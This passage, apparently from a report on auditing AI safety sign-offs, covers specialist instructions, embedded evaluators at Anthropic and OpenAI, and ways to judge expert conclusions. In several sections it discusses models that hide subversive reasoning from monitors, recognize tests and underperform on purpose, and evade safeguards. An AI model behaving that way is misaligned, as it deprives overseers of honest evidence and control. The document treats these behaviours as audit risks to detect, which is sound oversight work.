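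Newsom also assembled a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Embedding would strengthen an evaluator's access if the law guaranteed it, but someone who works beside a developer's staff for months may adopt their point of view.

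### Whether developers should pay their auditors

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, makes the strongest recent case against a market in AI audits in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He was answering Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Under Freedman's plan, the government would set safety outcomes and license private organizations to verify them, and developers who opt in would get partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman believes this would insulate technical facts from politics.

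Scholl compares these organizations to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't like a rating could go to another agency. The government certified the agencies, as it would the verifiers. A strict agency would have lost its customers at once, whereas the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten the firm. He adds that fines on auditors can be trivial, such as the $745,000 that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid.

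He also doubts that customers would demand strict audits. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because a fire would endanger them. A company buying an AI model would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and may prefer a developer that spends its time on new features.

Brundage and colleagues support the use of private auditors. They argue that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves, and that governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity and speed needed. They call for disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and a body modeled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or Fathom, which could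 gain from a larger role for private auditors, but the proposals would also restrict such organizations.

Scholl is right that a license is not enough. California's law, SB 813, bans fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't remove the fear of losing customers, which was enough to sway the rating agencies without a bonus for each good rating. The law gives developers no protection from lawsuits, so one part of Scholl's objection to Freedman's plan doesn't apply to it. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, which would shield licensed verifiers from most claims.

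His case against random assignment is weaker. He thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing. But the body that assigns the work could give more of it to evaluators whose earlier findings had held up, so evaluators would compete on accuracy instead of price and speed.

Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements for audits can stop developers from testing for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how precisely the law defines an adequate test.

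Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. A lenient evaluator might then face embarrassment within months, instead of a penalty ten years later. For this to work, the contract with the developer has to let the evaluator publish enough detail for a rival to find any mistakes.

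## Agreeing the specialist's work, access and right to report

Once an auditor has found a suitable specialist, the two should agree in writing on the question, the evidence the specialist will see, and the report the auditor will get. Otherwise, the auditor may discover too late that the specialist answered a slightly different question or never saw the model's failed attempts.

### The written instruction

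AS 1210 requires an auditor to document an understanding with an outside specialist. The PCAOB wants it to cover:

1. the specialist's responsibilities, including the objectives of the work;
2. the nature of the work, such as testing the company's process or producing an independent estimate;
3. how far the specialist is responsible for the data, the significant assumptions and the methods;
4. the specialist's duty to report on the work, its results and the conclusions.

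For a safety sign-off, the second item is mostly a choice between reviewing the developer's test and running a new one. A review is cheaper and can expose bad reasoning, but the specialist has to take the developer's results as given. The score from a new test may be wrong for the same reason as the first if both tests use the same tasks. A sensible compromise is to review the whole test and rerun part of it.

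Without the third item, the auditor and the specialist could easily each assume that the other had checked the logs.

The auditor must also tell the specialist about anything that could affect the work, including how the company reached its estimate, whether it used its own specialists, and which rules apply. For an AI developer, this would include the safety framework, the planned release date, and the names and roles of the experts who signed. But a specialist who hears the developer's conclusion first may find it hard to reach a different one. The auditor can withhold that conclusion until the specialist has looked at the raw results and written down a first view.

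Finally, the auditor has to coordinate the specialist's work with the rest of the audit. If the auditor finds that a test run is missing from the logs, the specialist needs to know before judging the score.

ISA 620 requires a similar agreement, but it only has to be in writing when appropriate. A written agreement is always appropriate for a safety sign-off, because the developer's confidentiality terms could stop the specialist from telling the auditor something important.

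An instruction for the invented bioweapons sign-off might read:

> The specialist will decide whether the evidence supports the developer's assumption that outside users will get little more out of the model than the developer's testers did. The auditor will check that the logs are complete. The specialist will evaluate the elicitation and scoring and read every attempt at the 47 unsolved tasks. The specialist will also choose ten of those tasks and rerun them, with ten attempts at each, on the version of the model due for release. A biologist, instructed separately, will judge whether the tasks represent real steps toward a weapon. By 10 March the specialist will report to the auditor on the work, the results, the conclusion, anything the developer withheld, and what evidence could change the conclusion. The developer may correct factual errors in a draft but has no say over the conclusion.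 The specialist will tell the auditor within one working day if the developer refuses or delays access, and may spend up to five extra days on any unexpected problem.

The five extra days are there because a detailed instruction can be too rigid. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

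A vague instruction would be:

> The specialist will review the developer's bioweapons evaluation and advise the auditor whether it is reasonable.

A specialist could satisfy this agreement by spending an afternoon reading the developer's summary and replying that the approach is reasonable. "Reasonable" might mean that the test resembles other developers' tests, or that its result justifies release. The agreement also makes nobody responsible for the logs or for elicitation. Under AS 1210, the auditor must later compare the specialist's work with the agreement, and almost any work would satisfy it.

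### How access limits the conclusion

The first instruction depends on the developer allowing the reruns. Suppose the model's 3 successes were partly luck, and its chance of success on each attempt is 6%. It would then have about a 0.2% chance (0.94¹⁰⁰) of failing all 100 of the specialist's attempts, so 100 failures would come close to ruling this explanation out. If the developer allowed only ten attempts in total, the model would fail them all 54% of the time, and the specialist would learn very little from ten failures.

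Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to best practice as of January 2026, as a starting point for all frontier AI developers. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company.

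AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Because nobody can do this today, every current opinion on a safety sign-off assumes some honesty on the developer's part, and the specialist should record each assumption of this kind. At AAL-1, for example, a specialist might have to assume that the model under test is the one the developer will release.

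The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

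A specialist's access can also end too soon. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration. It therefore could not report on the safeguards that users got.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

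Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited outside assessors into their offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's executives compare this to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the banks, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

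NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic is developing:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
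3. Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Its protocols cover scope, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

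| Developer and assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessment by six METR staff | Office, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | First tier | Needs Anthropic's approval |
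| Anthropic and Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, and checks on whether models behave as intended | Early stage, more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls; six staff for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence |
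| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying the model's internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Saved versions of the model, records of its behavior, and monitoring records from that run | Reports to come, under OpenAI's protocols |
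| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations; six weeks on site | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets rewards for doing well at tasks.)

Press reports differ about what Anthropic keeps from METR. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Tom's Hardware France says Anthropic can ask METR to remove these categories from what it publishes. An auditor would need the contract to know which is right. The difference matters because information that METR has seen can still inform its conclusions, even if METR can't publish it.

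The Accenture arrangement could affect Faculty's objectivity. Tom's Hardware France reports that Anthropic and Accenture, Faculty's parent company, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, so Faculty could end up testing safeguards that Accenture helped build. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but under AS 1210 an auditor would still have to consider their business relationship before using Faculty's work.

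Goodfire's work at OpenAI is also unlike an audit. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. thezvi also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's findings may still be useful evidence about a training run, because its staff are there to find faults.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is the closest of these to the written instruction that AS 1210 requires. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims:

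1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive to subvert their alignment or controls.
2. Models do not try to do so even in demanding tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).
3. They have not tried to do so while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will report first on the claim about training incentives, and then on the other three claims together. Asking Apollo to report on these four claims is better than asking it to review OpenAI's alignment work, because each claim can turn out to be false.

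The third claim depends on the fourth. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in OpenAI's records, the models may not have made any, or they may have hidden their reasoning well enough that nobody noticed. An auditor should therefore give that finding little weight until Apollo has shown that OpenAI's monitors would catch such reasoning.

### Whether OpenAI kept its September promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers think the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the messages OpenAI staff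 send one another on Slack.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had proposed that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones is not a neutral party, because the article discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI.

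OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise, because an employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. But Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so the terms are better in one respect than those of OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organizations gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. thezvi is glad that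 OpenAI voluntarily brought in credible assessors, but notes that the company linked the program to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

The developers have a reason for keeping some control. According to CNA, they worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and METR now works with both companies. But information a company regards as a trade secret can also be important for judging a model's risks.

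### How restrictions weaken the evidence

The PCAOB expects the auditor to do more work, or ask the specialist to do it, when the specialist's report contains restrictions, disclaimers or limitations that affect how the auditor can use it. How much more is necessary depends on whether the restriction affects what the specialist saw or only what the public can read.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover one training run, so its findings may not apply to a later model from a different run. An auditor should ask which run produced the model covered by the sign-off and get separate evidence if METR did not examine that run.

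OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can speak to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose 40 people worked on a training run and four have serious doubts about it. An assessor who picked eight at random would have about a 61% chance of including at least one doubter. If the developer picked the eight, the chance could be zero, and the assessor couldn't tell. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing names from the organization chart and interviewing those people in private.

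Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo can publish the finding. If the weekend falls outside the period Apollo may examine, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined, but not the account itself.

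A good argument for this rule is that people make mistakes in casual conversation, while a formal statement commits the company. But a refusal is hard to interpret, since OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong or because the engineer was right. The auditor should ask for the monitoring records from that weekend.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavorable. An outsider can't easily check which reason applied. If METR cannot see the architecture of an Anthropic model, it may be unable to confirm that the model does its important reasoning in text that a monitor can read. That gap matters a great deal if the sign-off relies on such a monitor. In that case, one specialist could examine the architecture on site under a strict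 confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive material.

If the auditor can read the full version, redactions in the public report weaken the evidence only for everyone else, including other evaluators who might have spotted a mistake. The assessor should at least disclose where the redactions are.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions about an Anthropic risk report. There were no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but METR noted that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey. It also said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. An auditor who read only that there were no redactions to comment on could easily have thought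 the public evidence was complete.

**Approval to publish.** An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish can still tell the auditor everything, if the contract allows it, but its public silence doesn't show that it found nothing wrong. For the invented bioweapons sign-off, SecureBio's kind of review would be more relevant than any of the four assessments at OpenAI, which focus on alignment and safeguards. SecureBio is in the tier with the weakest publication rights, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding those rights.

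### Relying on an assessor who works for the developer

All these assessors have agreements with developers, not with auditors. Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, does not answer to an auditor at Anthropic or OpenAI. The auditor can't choose METR's questions, extend its visit or demand its notes. Before relying on an assessor's report, the auditor would have to evaluate it like the work of any other expert the developer uses.

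To do that, the auditor would need:

- the full report, with the developer's redactions marked;
- the agreement between the developer and the assessor, including its terms on payment, access and publication;
- a list of what the assessor asked for and did not get, including interviews and attestations;
- the exact models, safeguards and dates that the assessor examined;
- drafts of the report and the developer's comments on them;
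- a private conversation with the assessor, with written permission from the developer to answer questions fully.

The auditor should ask for the permission before the assessor starts work, while the developer can still add it to the agreement. If the developer refuses, the auditor can rely only on what the assessor is allowed to disclose, and will probably have to hire a specialist to cover the gaps.

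The dates matter because developers change their systems quickly. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes. An auditor reviewing a sign-off in November could use their report as evidence about the July system, but would need someone to test the current system before relying on it for a release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

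## Judging whether the specialist's conclusion is sound

Once the specialist has reported, the auditor must decide whether to accept a conclusion that nobody on the audit team could have reached alone. Philosophers see this as a problem laypeople have with any expert, and they mostly consider which person to trust. The auditing standards focus on whether the work is sound. An auditor can use both approaches.

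### Goldman's problem

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert trusts blindly. Alvin Goldman disagreed in *Experts* (2001). He accepted that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but thought they could have separate reasons to believe the expert's reasons are good. For example, a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

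In his version of the problem, two experts contradict each other, and the layperson has no useful opinion on the subject and no time to become an expert. An auditor is in this position when the specialist disagrees with the developer's expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
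3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the appraisals behind degrees and licenses;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

### The experts' arguments

An expert's argument contains statements that a layperson can check, which Goldman calls exoteric, and statements that only another expert can check, which he calls esoteric. In the invented bioweapons sign-off, the model solved 3 of 50 tasks. "The developer stopped each attempt after twenty minutes" is exoteric, because the times are in the logs, while "The model would have solved more tasks with more time" is esoteric. The auditor can check every exoteric statement on both sides, and an expert who gets several of them wrong has probably been careless with the esoteric ones too.

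For the esoteric statements, Goldman suggests watching how the experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. The auditor can notice this without understanding the objections. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone is good at debating.

An auditor can reduce that problem by holding the exchange in writing, allowing a few days for each reply, and keeping a list of unanswered objections. A generalist may still mistake a confident reply for a good one. Evidence from such an exchange is fairly strong when the dispute is about what the logs contain, but weak when it is about how models behave.

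### Why agreement counts for little

Suppose an expert would approve 90% of sound sign-offs and 30% of unsound ones. An approval from this expert triples the odds that a sign-off is sound (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3). If the auditor starts at even odds, one approval raises the chance that it is sound to 75%. A second approval raises it to 90% if it comes from an expert with the same approval rates whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

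If the second expert merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 75%. Goldman shows that the copying doesn't even have to be complete. In general, the second approval multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(second approves | first approves, sign-off sound) ÷ P(second approves | first approves, sign-off unsound)

If the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time whether or not the sign-off is sound, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the agreement adds no evidence that the sign-off is sound. A few independent experts can therefore provide stronger evidence than a larger group who all follow the same expert.

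Several machine learning safety experts can make the same mistake for the same reason. People who learned to test models in the same research group may stop elicitation at the same point. Two specialists who read the same incomplete logs will both overlook the absent runs, even if they have never met. Five people who sign off from one developer's safety team may all have the same manager and know the same launch date. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence similarly warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

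*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models acting as judges was worth only about 2.18 independent votes because their errors overlapped. The formula is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, here 0.391. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

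Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first result comes partly from multiple-choice questions and the second from preferences between answers, which may explain the difference.

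The studies are directly relevant if the developer and the specialist both used language models to score the test, because the two sets of scores could contain the same errors. But an auditor can't apply the figure of 2.18 to a panel of human researchers.

The field also has no settled consensus for an auditor to consult. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds a "complete void on consensus formation". The paper covers AI policy, which is broader than model testing, but an auditor who reads that "most researchers agree" should still ask who measured that agreement.

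A second expert's agreement is stronger evidence when that expert could easily have disagreed. According to Goldman, this can happen when the second expert reaches the conclusion by a separate route, such as a new experiment, or studies the first expert's reasoning and considers objections that the first one missed. An auditor who hires a second specialist can ask for either.

### Appraisals, interests and track records

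Appraisals by other experts are a weak guide in this field. Goldman points out that a credential rests on agreement, because established experts certify people who have learned the methods and beliefs they consider basic. If those methods are poor, the credential is evidence of training in poor methods. An appraisal is more useful when the appraiser has a good record. For example, a researcher whose predictions about safeguards have repeatedly come true is well placed to judge who else understands safeguards.

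A layperson can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap is large enough to worry about, though it doesn't prove bias, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. If the developer's expert owns shares in the developer and the auditor's specialist does not, the auditor has a reason to give the specialist more weight.

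A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to see. Goldman gives the example of researchers exaggerating how conclusive their findings are because the field needs funding. AI evaluators have an incentive to make their tests sound more informative than they are, and a second evaluator probably has the same incentive.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence, because laypeople can sometimes check a statement later that only an expert could judge when it was made. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Predictions about AI safeguards can become checkable within weeks. Goldman adds that a right answer is better evidence when there were many possible answers. A specialist who correctly predicts which method will defeat a safeguard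 therefore gives stronger evidence of expertise than one who correctly predicts only that some method will.

The philosopher Neil Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes a weakness in judging experts by their track records. If new brake pads work, the mechanic was competent to fit them, but the car may not have needed them. Similarly, in AI safety, a specialist who breaks a safeguard has proved that it was breakable, but a year without a catastrophe doesn't prove that a specialist was right to declare a model safe, because such a year would be expected even if the model were several times more dangerous than the specialist thought. Track records are therefore good evidence about specialists who find faults but much weaker evidence about those who find none. Before relying on a favorable conclusion, the auditor should look for earlier favorable conclusions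 by the same specialist that other people tried hard to overturn and couldn't.

### Whether a layperson can use these criteria at all

Levy agrees that people use criteria like these, but objects more generally that the criteria only help them extend trust they already have to new people and claims. To apply the criteria properly, they would need the expertise they lack. For example, scientists rely on one another's work all the time, so their lack of independence is not in itself suspicious, and only someone who knows the field can tell how much reliance is too much. He compares a layperson judging between experts to an expert speaking outside their own field, and thinks both are unreliable.

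He is right that a generalist auditor should not pick a winner by counting unanswered objections. But he is mainly concerned with lasting public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which laypeople watch from outside and one side may be trying to confuse them. An auditor can question both experts in private, read their working papers and pay for a new test. This access lets the auditor use Goldman's criteria to decide what to investigate next, though it doesn't make the auditor competent to decide a technical question.

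Mizrahi is more skeptical about the experts themselves. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. Even if he is right, a specialist can read a log or rerun a test that the auditor could not. His argument applies mainly to statements such as "attackers are unlikely to manage this", so an auditor should give more weight to what the specialist observed than to what they consider likely.

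### How the standards approach the question

Under paragraph .09 of the PCAOB's AS 1210, the auditor reviews the specialist's report and considers whether the work matches what the two agreed. The auditor also considers whether the findings are consistent with the results of the specialist's work, the other evidence, and what the auditor knows about the company. Paragraph 12 of the AUASB's version of ISA 620 also requires important assumptions and methods to be relevant and reasonable, and important source data to be relevant, complete and accurate.

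The auditor's checks also depend on what the specialist did. The AUASB explains that if the specialist reviewed the company's assumptions, the auditor mainly checks whether the review was adequate. If the specialist produced a separate estimate, the auditor may instead focus on the specialist's own assumptions and methods.

A generalist can turn these requirements into eight checks. The cheapest come first, because a failure there may make the rest unnecessary.

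1. Compare the report with the written instruction. *Failure:* the specialist agreed to make ten attempts at each of ten tasks but made only three, because the developer closed the test account early.
2. Confirm which model, safeguards and data the specialist examined, and on what dates. *Failure:* the specialist tested a version saved before the last round of training, which nobody outside the company will ever use.
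3. Write each conclusion beside the result that supports it. *Failure:* the model failed ten written laboratory tasks, and the specialist concluded that it "gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies making the same mistake when they test a model on multiple-choice science questions and then claim that it can reason.
4. Find out what happened to the awkward results. *Failure:* thirty of the hundred attempts crashed, and the specialist counted them as tasks the model couldn't do.
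5. List the significant assumptions and ask where each one came from. *Failure:* the specialist assumed that attackers would write only in English because the developer's test plan did. The two experts agree, but only because one copied the other.
6. Ask the specialist to show that the method can find a problem when there is one. *Failure:* an older model that is known to solve some of the tasks also scores zero in the specialist's setup, so the setup is probably broken.
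7. Compare the findings with the rest of the audit file. *Failure:* the specialist concluded that the safeguards block dangerous requests, but the developer's abuse team has records of users who got answers.
8. Ask for the best case against the conclusion, and for a result that would have changed it. *Failure:* the specialist can't think of one.

For most of these checks, the auditor needs the specialist's working papers as well as the report. The AUASB also suggests watching the specialist at work and confirming facts with third parties. If the source data are too technical for the auditor to test, the specialist can test them, and the auditor can either supervise the tests or ask how the specialist did them.

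Work that fails a check can sometimes be useful. If the specialist made three attempts instead of ten, the auditor can still use the results to support a narrower conclusion. If the setup could not detect the ability being tested, a low score is not evidence that the model lacks it. In either case, paragraph .12 of AS 1210 requires the auditor to do more work, or ask the specialist to do it, until the evidence is sufficient.

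Auditors can be tempted to make these checks only when they dislike the specialist's conclusion, because disagreement with the sign-off creates a problem for everyone, while agreement lets the audit finish on time. The PCAOB counts information as audit evidence whether it supports or contradicts management. Yet Weaver's *Under New Management* reports that PCAOB research found some auditors had failed to consider contradictory evidence from their specialists.

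### When the specialist and the developer's expert disagree

Suppose the developer's expert puts the chance that outside users will get dangerous help from the model within a year at 5%, and the auditor's specialist puts it at 40%. The auditor should first find the assumption they disagree about. Each expert can list their reasoning as short statements, then mark which of the other's statements they accept. They may agree about the logs, the tasks and the likely attackers, and disagree only about why the model failed 47 tasks. The developer's expert thinks it lacked the knowledge, while the specialist thinks it ran out of time.

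Levy concedes that judging between two answers may take less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the judge can build on what the experts agree on. A dispute over whether the model ran out of time is also much easier to investigate than a dispute over whether the right figure is 5% or 40%.

The auditor can then ask both experts what result would settle their disagreement. They might agree to rerun twenty of the failed tasks with a limit of two hours instead of twenty minutes. Suppose the developer's expert expects the model to solve at most one, and the specialist expects it to solve at least six. A result of zero or one would favor the developer's expert, six or more would favor the specialist, and anything in between would favor neither. Both should write down their predictions before the test, along with how they might explain away a result that contradicts them. Otherwise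 the expert who was wrong may decide afterwards that the model was only guessing. The test lets the auditor judge an esoteric question by counting solved tasks, and it adds to both experts' track records.

Testing can't determine whether a 5% risk is acceptable, so if the experts disagree only about that, the auditor applies the limit in the developer's framework.

**Widening the uncertainty.** When there is no time for a test, the auditor can report that the evidence supports any risk estimate from 5% to 40%. Reporting the average, 22.5%, would be worse because neither expert believes it and it hides their disagreement. The disagreement may not matter if the developer's framework allows release at any risk below 50%, but if the limit is 10%, whether release is allowed depends on which expert is right. The true figure may also lie outside the range, since two experts can miss the same thing.

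**Engaging a second specialist.** The AUASB suggests talking to a second specialist when the first one's findings don't fit the other evidence. Like the first, the second specialist should see the raw evidence before hearing anyone else's conclusion. The auditor should not treat the second opinion as a deciding vote. If it supports the developer, the auditor still needs to know what was wrong with the first specialist's argument. Hiring specialists until one approves the sign-off is opinion shopping, so the audit file should contain every specialist's view.

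**Declining to conclude.** If these steps don't resolve the problem, the auditor may not have sufficient appropriate evidence. The AUASB says the auditor may then need to give a modified opinion, an audit opinion with a stated reservation. For a safety sign-off, the auditor could conclude that the developer followed its review procedure but decline to say whether the model's risk is below the limit. The auditor should make clear that this is not a finding that the model is dangerous, because the developer's critics will probably read it as one.

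To explain the reservation, the auditor may want to describe the specialist's findings in the audit report, and may need the specialist's permission to do so. It is best to get that permission in the original agreement, before either knows what the findings will be.

### The objection that these checks test only coherence

Most of the eight checks compare one document with another. A critic could object that they show only whether the specialist's conclusion is coherent, and that a coherent conclusion can be false.

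Suppose the model recognizes when it is being tested and performs badly on purpose. The developer's score will be low, and the specialist's reruns and other evaluators' published results will roughly match it. The specialist's assumption that the model was trying will look consistent with everything in the file. The sixth check will also pass, because an older model that doesn't recognize tests will perform normally in the specialist's setup. The PCAOB's inspection staff say that a specialist's work "often is not entirely transparent to the auditor", so the auditor may have little chance of noticing the mistake.

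An audit gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of assurance but not proof. The PCAOB requires auditors to gather enough good evidence to provide "a reasonable basis" for their opinion, and nobody expects an oil company's auditor to measure the underground oil personally.

How much assurance a check gives depends on how often an unsound conclusion would pass it. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that the specialist's conclusion is sound, and that 95% of sound conclusions would pass a certain check. If 60% of unsound conclusions would also pass, a pass raises the chance to only about 79%. If 20% of them would pass, it rises to about 92%.

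Financial auditors have some experience from which to estimate how often their checks catch errors. Extraction shows how much oil a field held, companies correct their accounts, and over the years the profession learns which checks catch bad estimates. Auditors of safety sign-offs have hardly any of this experience, so they don't know whether their checks would catch 60% of unsound conclusions or 20%. Calling the result "reasonable assurance" could lead readers to trust it as much as they trust a financial audit.

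The objection is weaker against checks that can contradict a conclusion even when it looks sound in the documents, such as a rerun with a longer time limit, a test on a model with a known ability, or a prediction written down in advance. For each check in the file, the auditor can ask whether the conclusion could have been false and still passed. If the answer is yes for every check on an important claim, such as the claim that the model did not recognize the test, the auditor should not offer reasonable assurance on that claim, however well the documents agree.

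## What research and inspections show about auditors working with specialists

Most of the evidence on how auditors work with specialists comes from audits of company accounts, and much of it concerns fair values. A fair value is an estimate of what an asset would sell for. If similar assets are rarely sold, the estimate depends on a model and its assumptions, so auditors ask valuation specialists to help check it. Researchers have interviewed both groups and run experiments on auditors, and the PCAOB inspects audits and reports what went wrong. None of this work deals with AI safety sign-offs, but a generalist auditing one would also need a specialist's help, and would usually know less about the specialist's subject than a financial auditor knows about valuation.

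### Griffith's interviews

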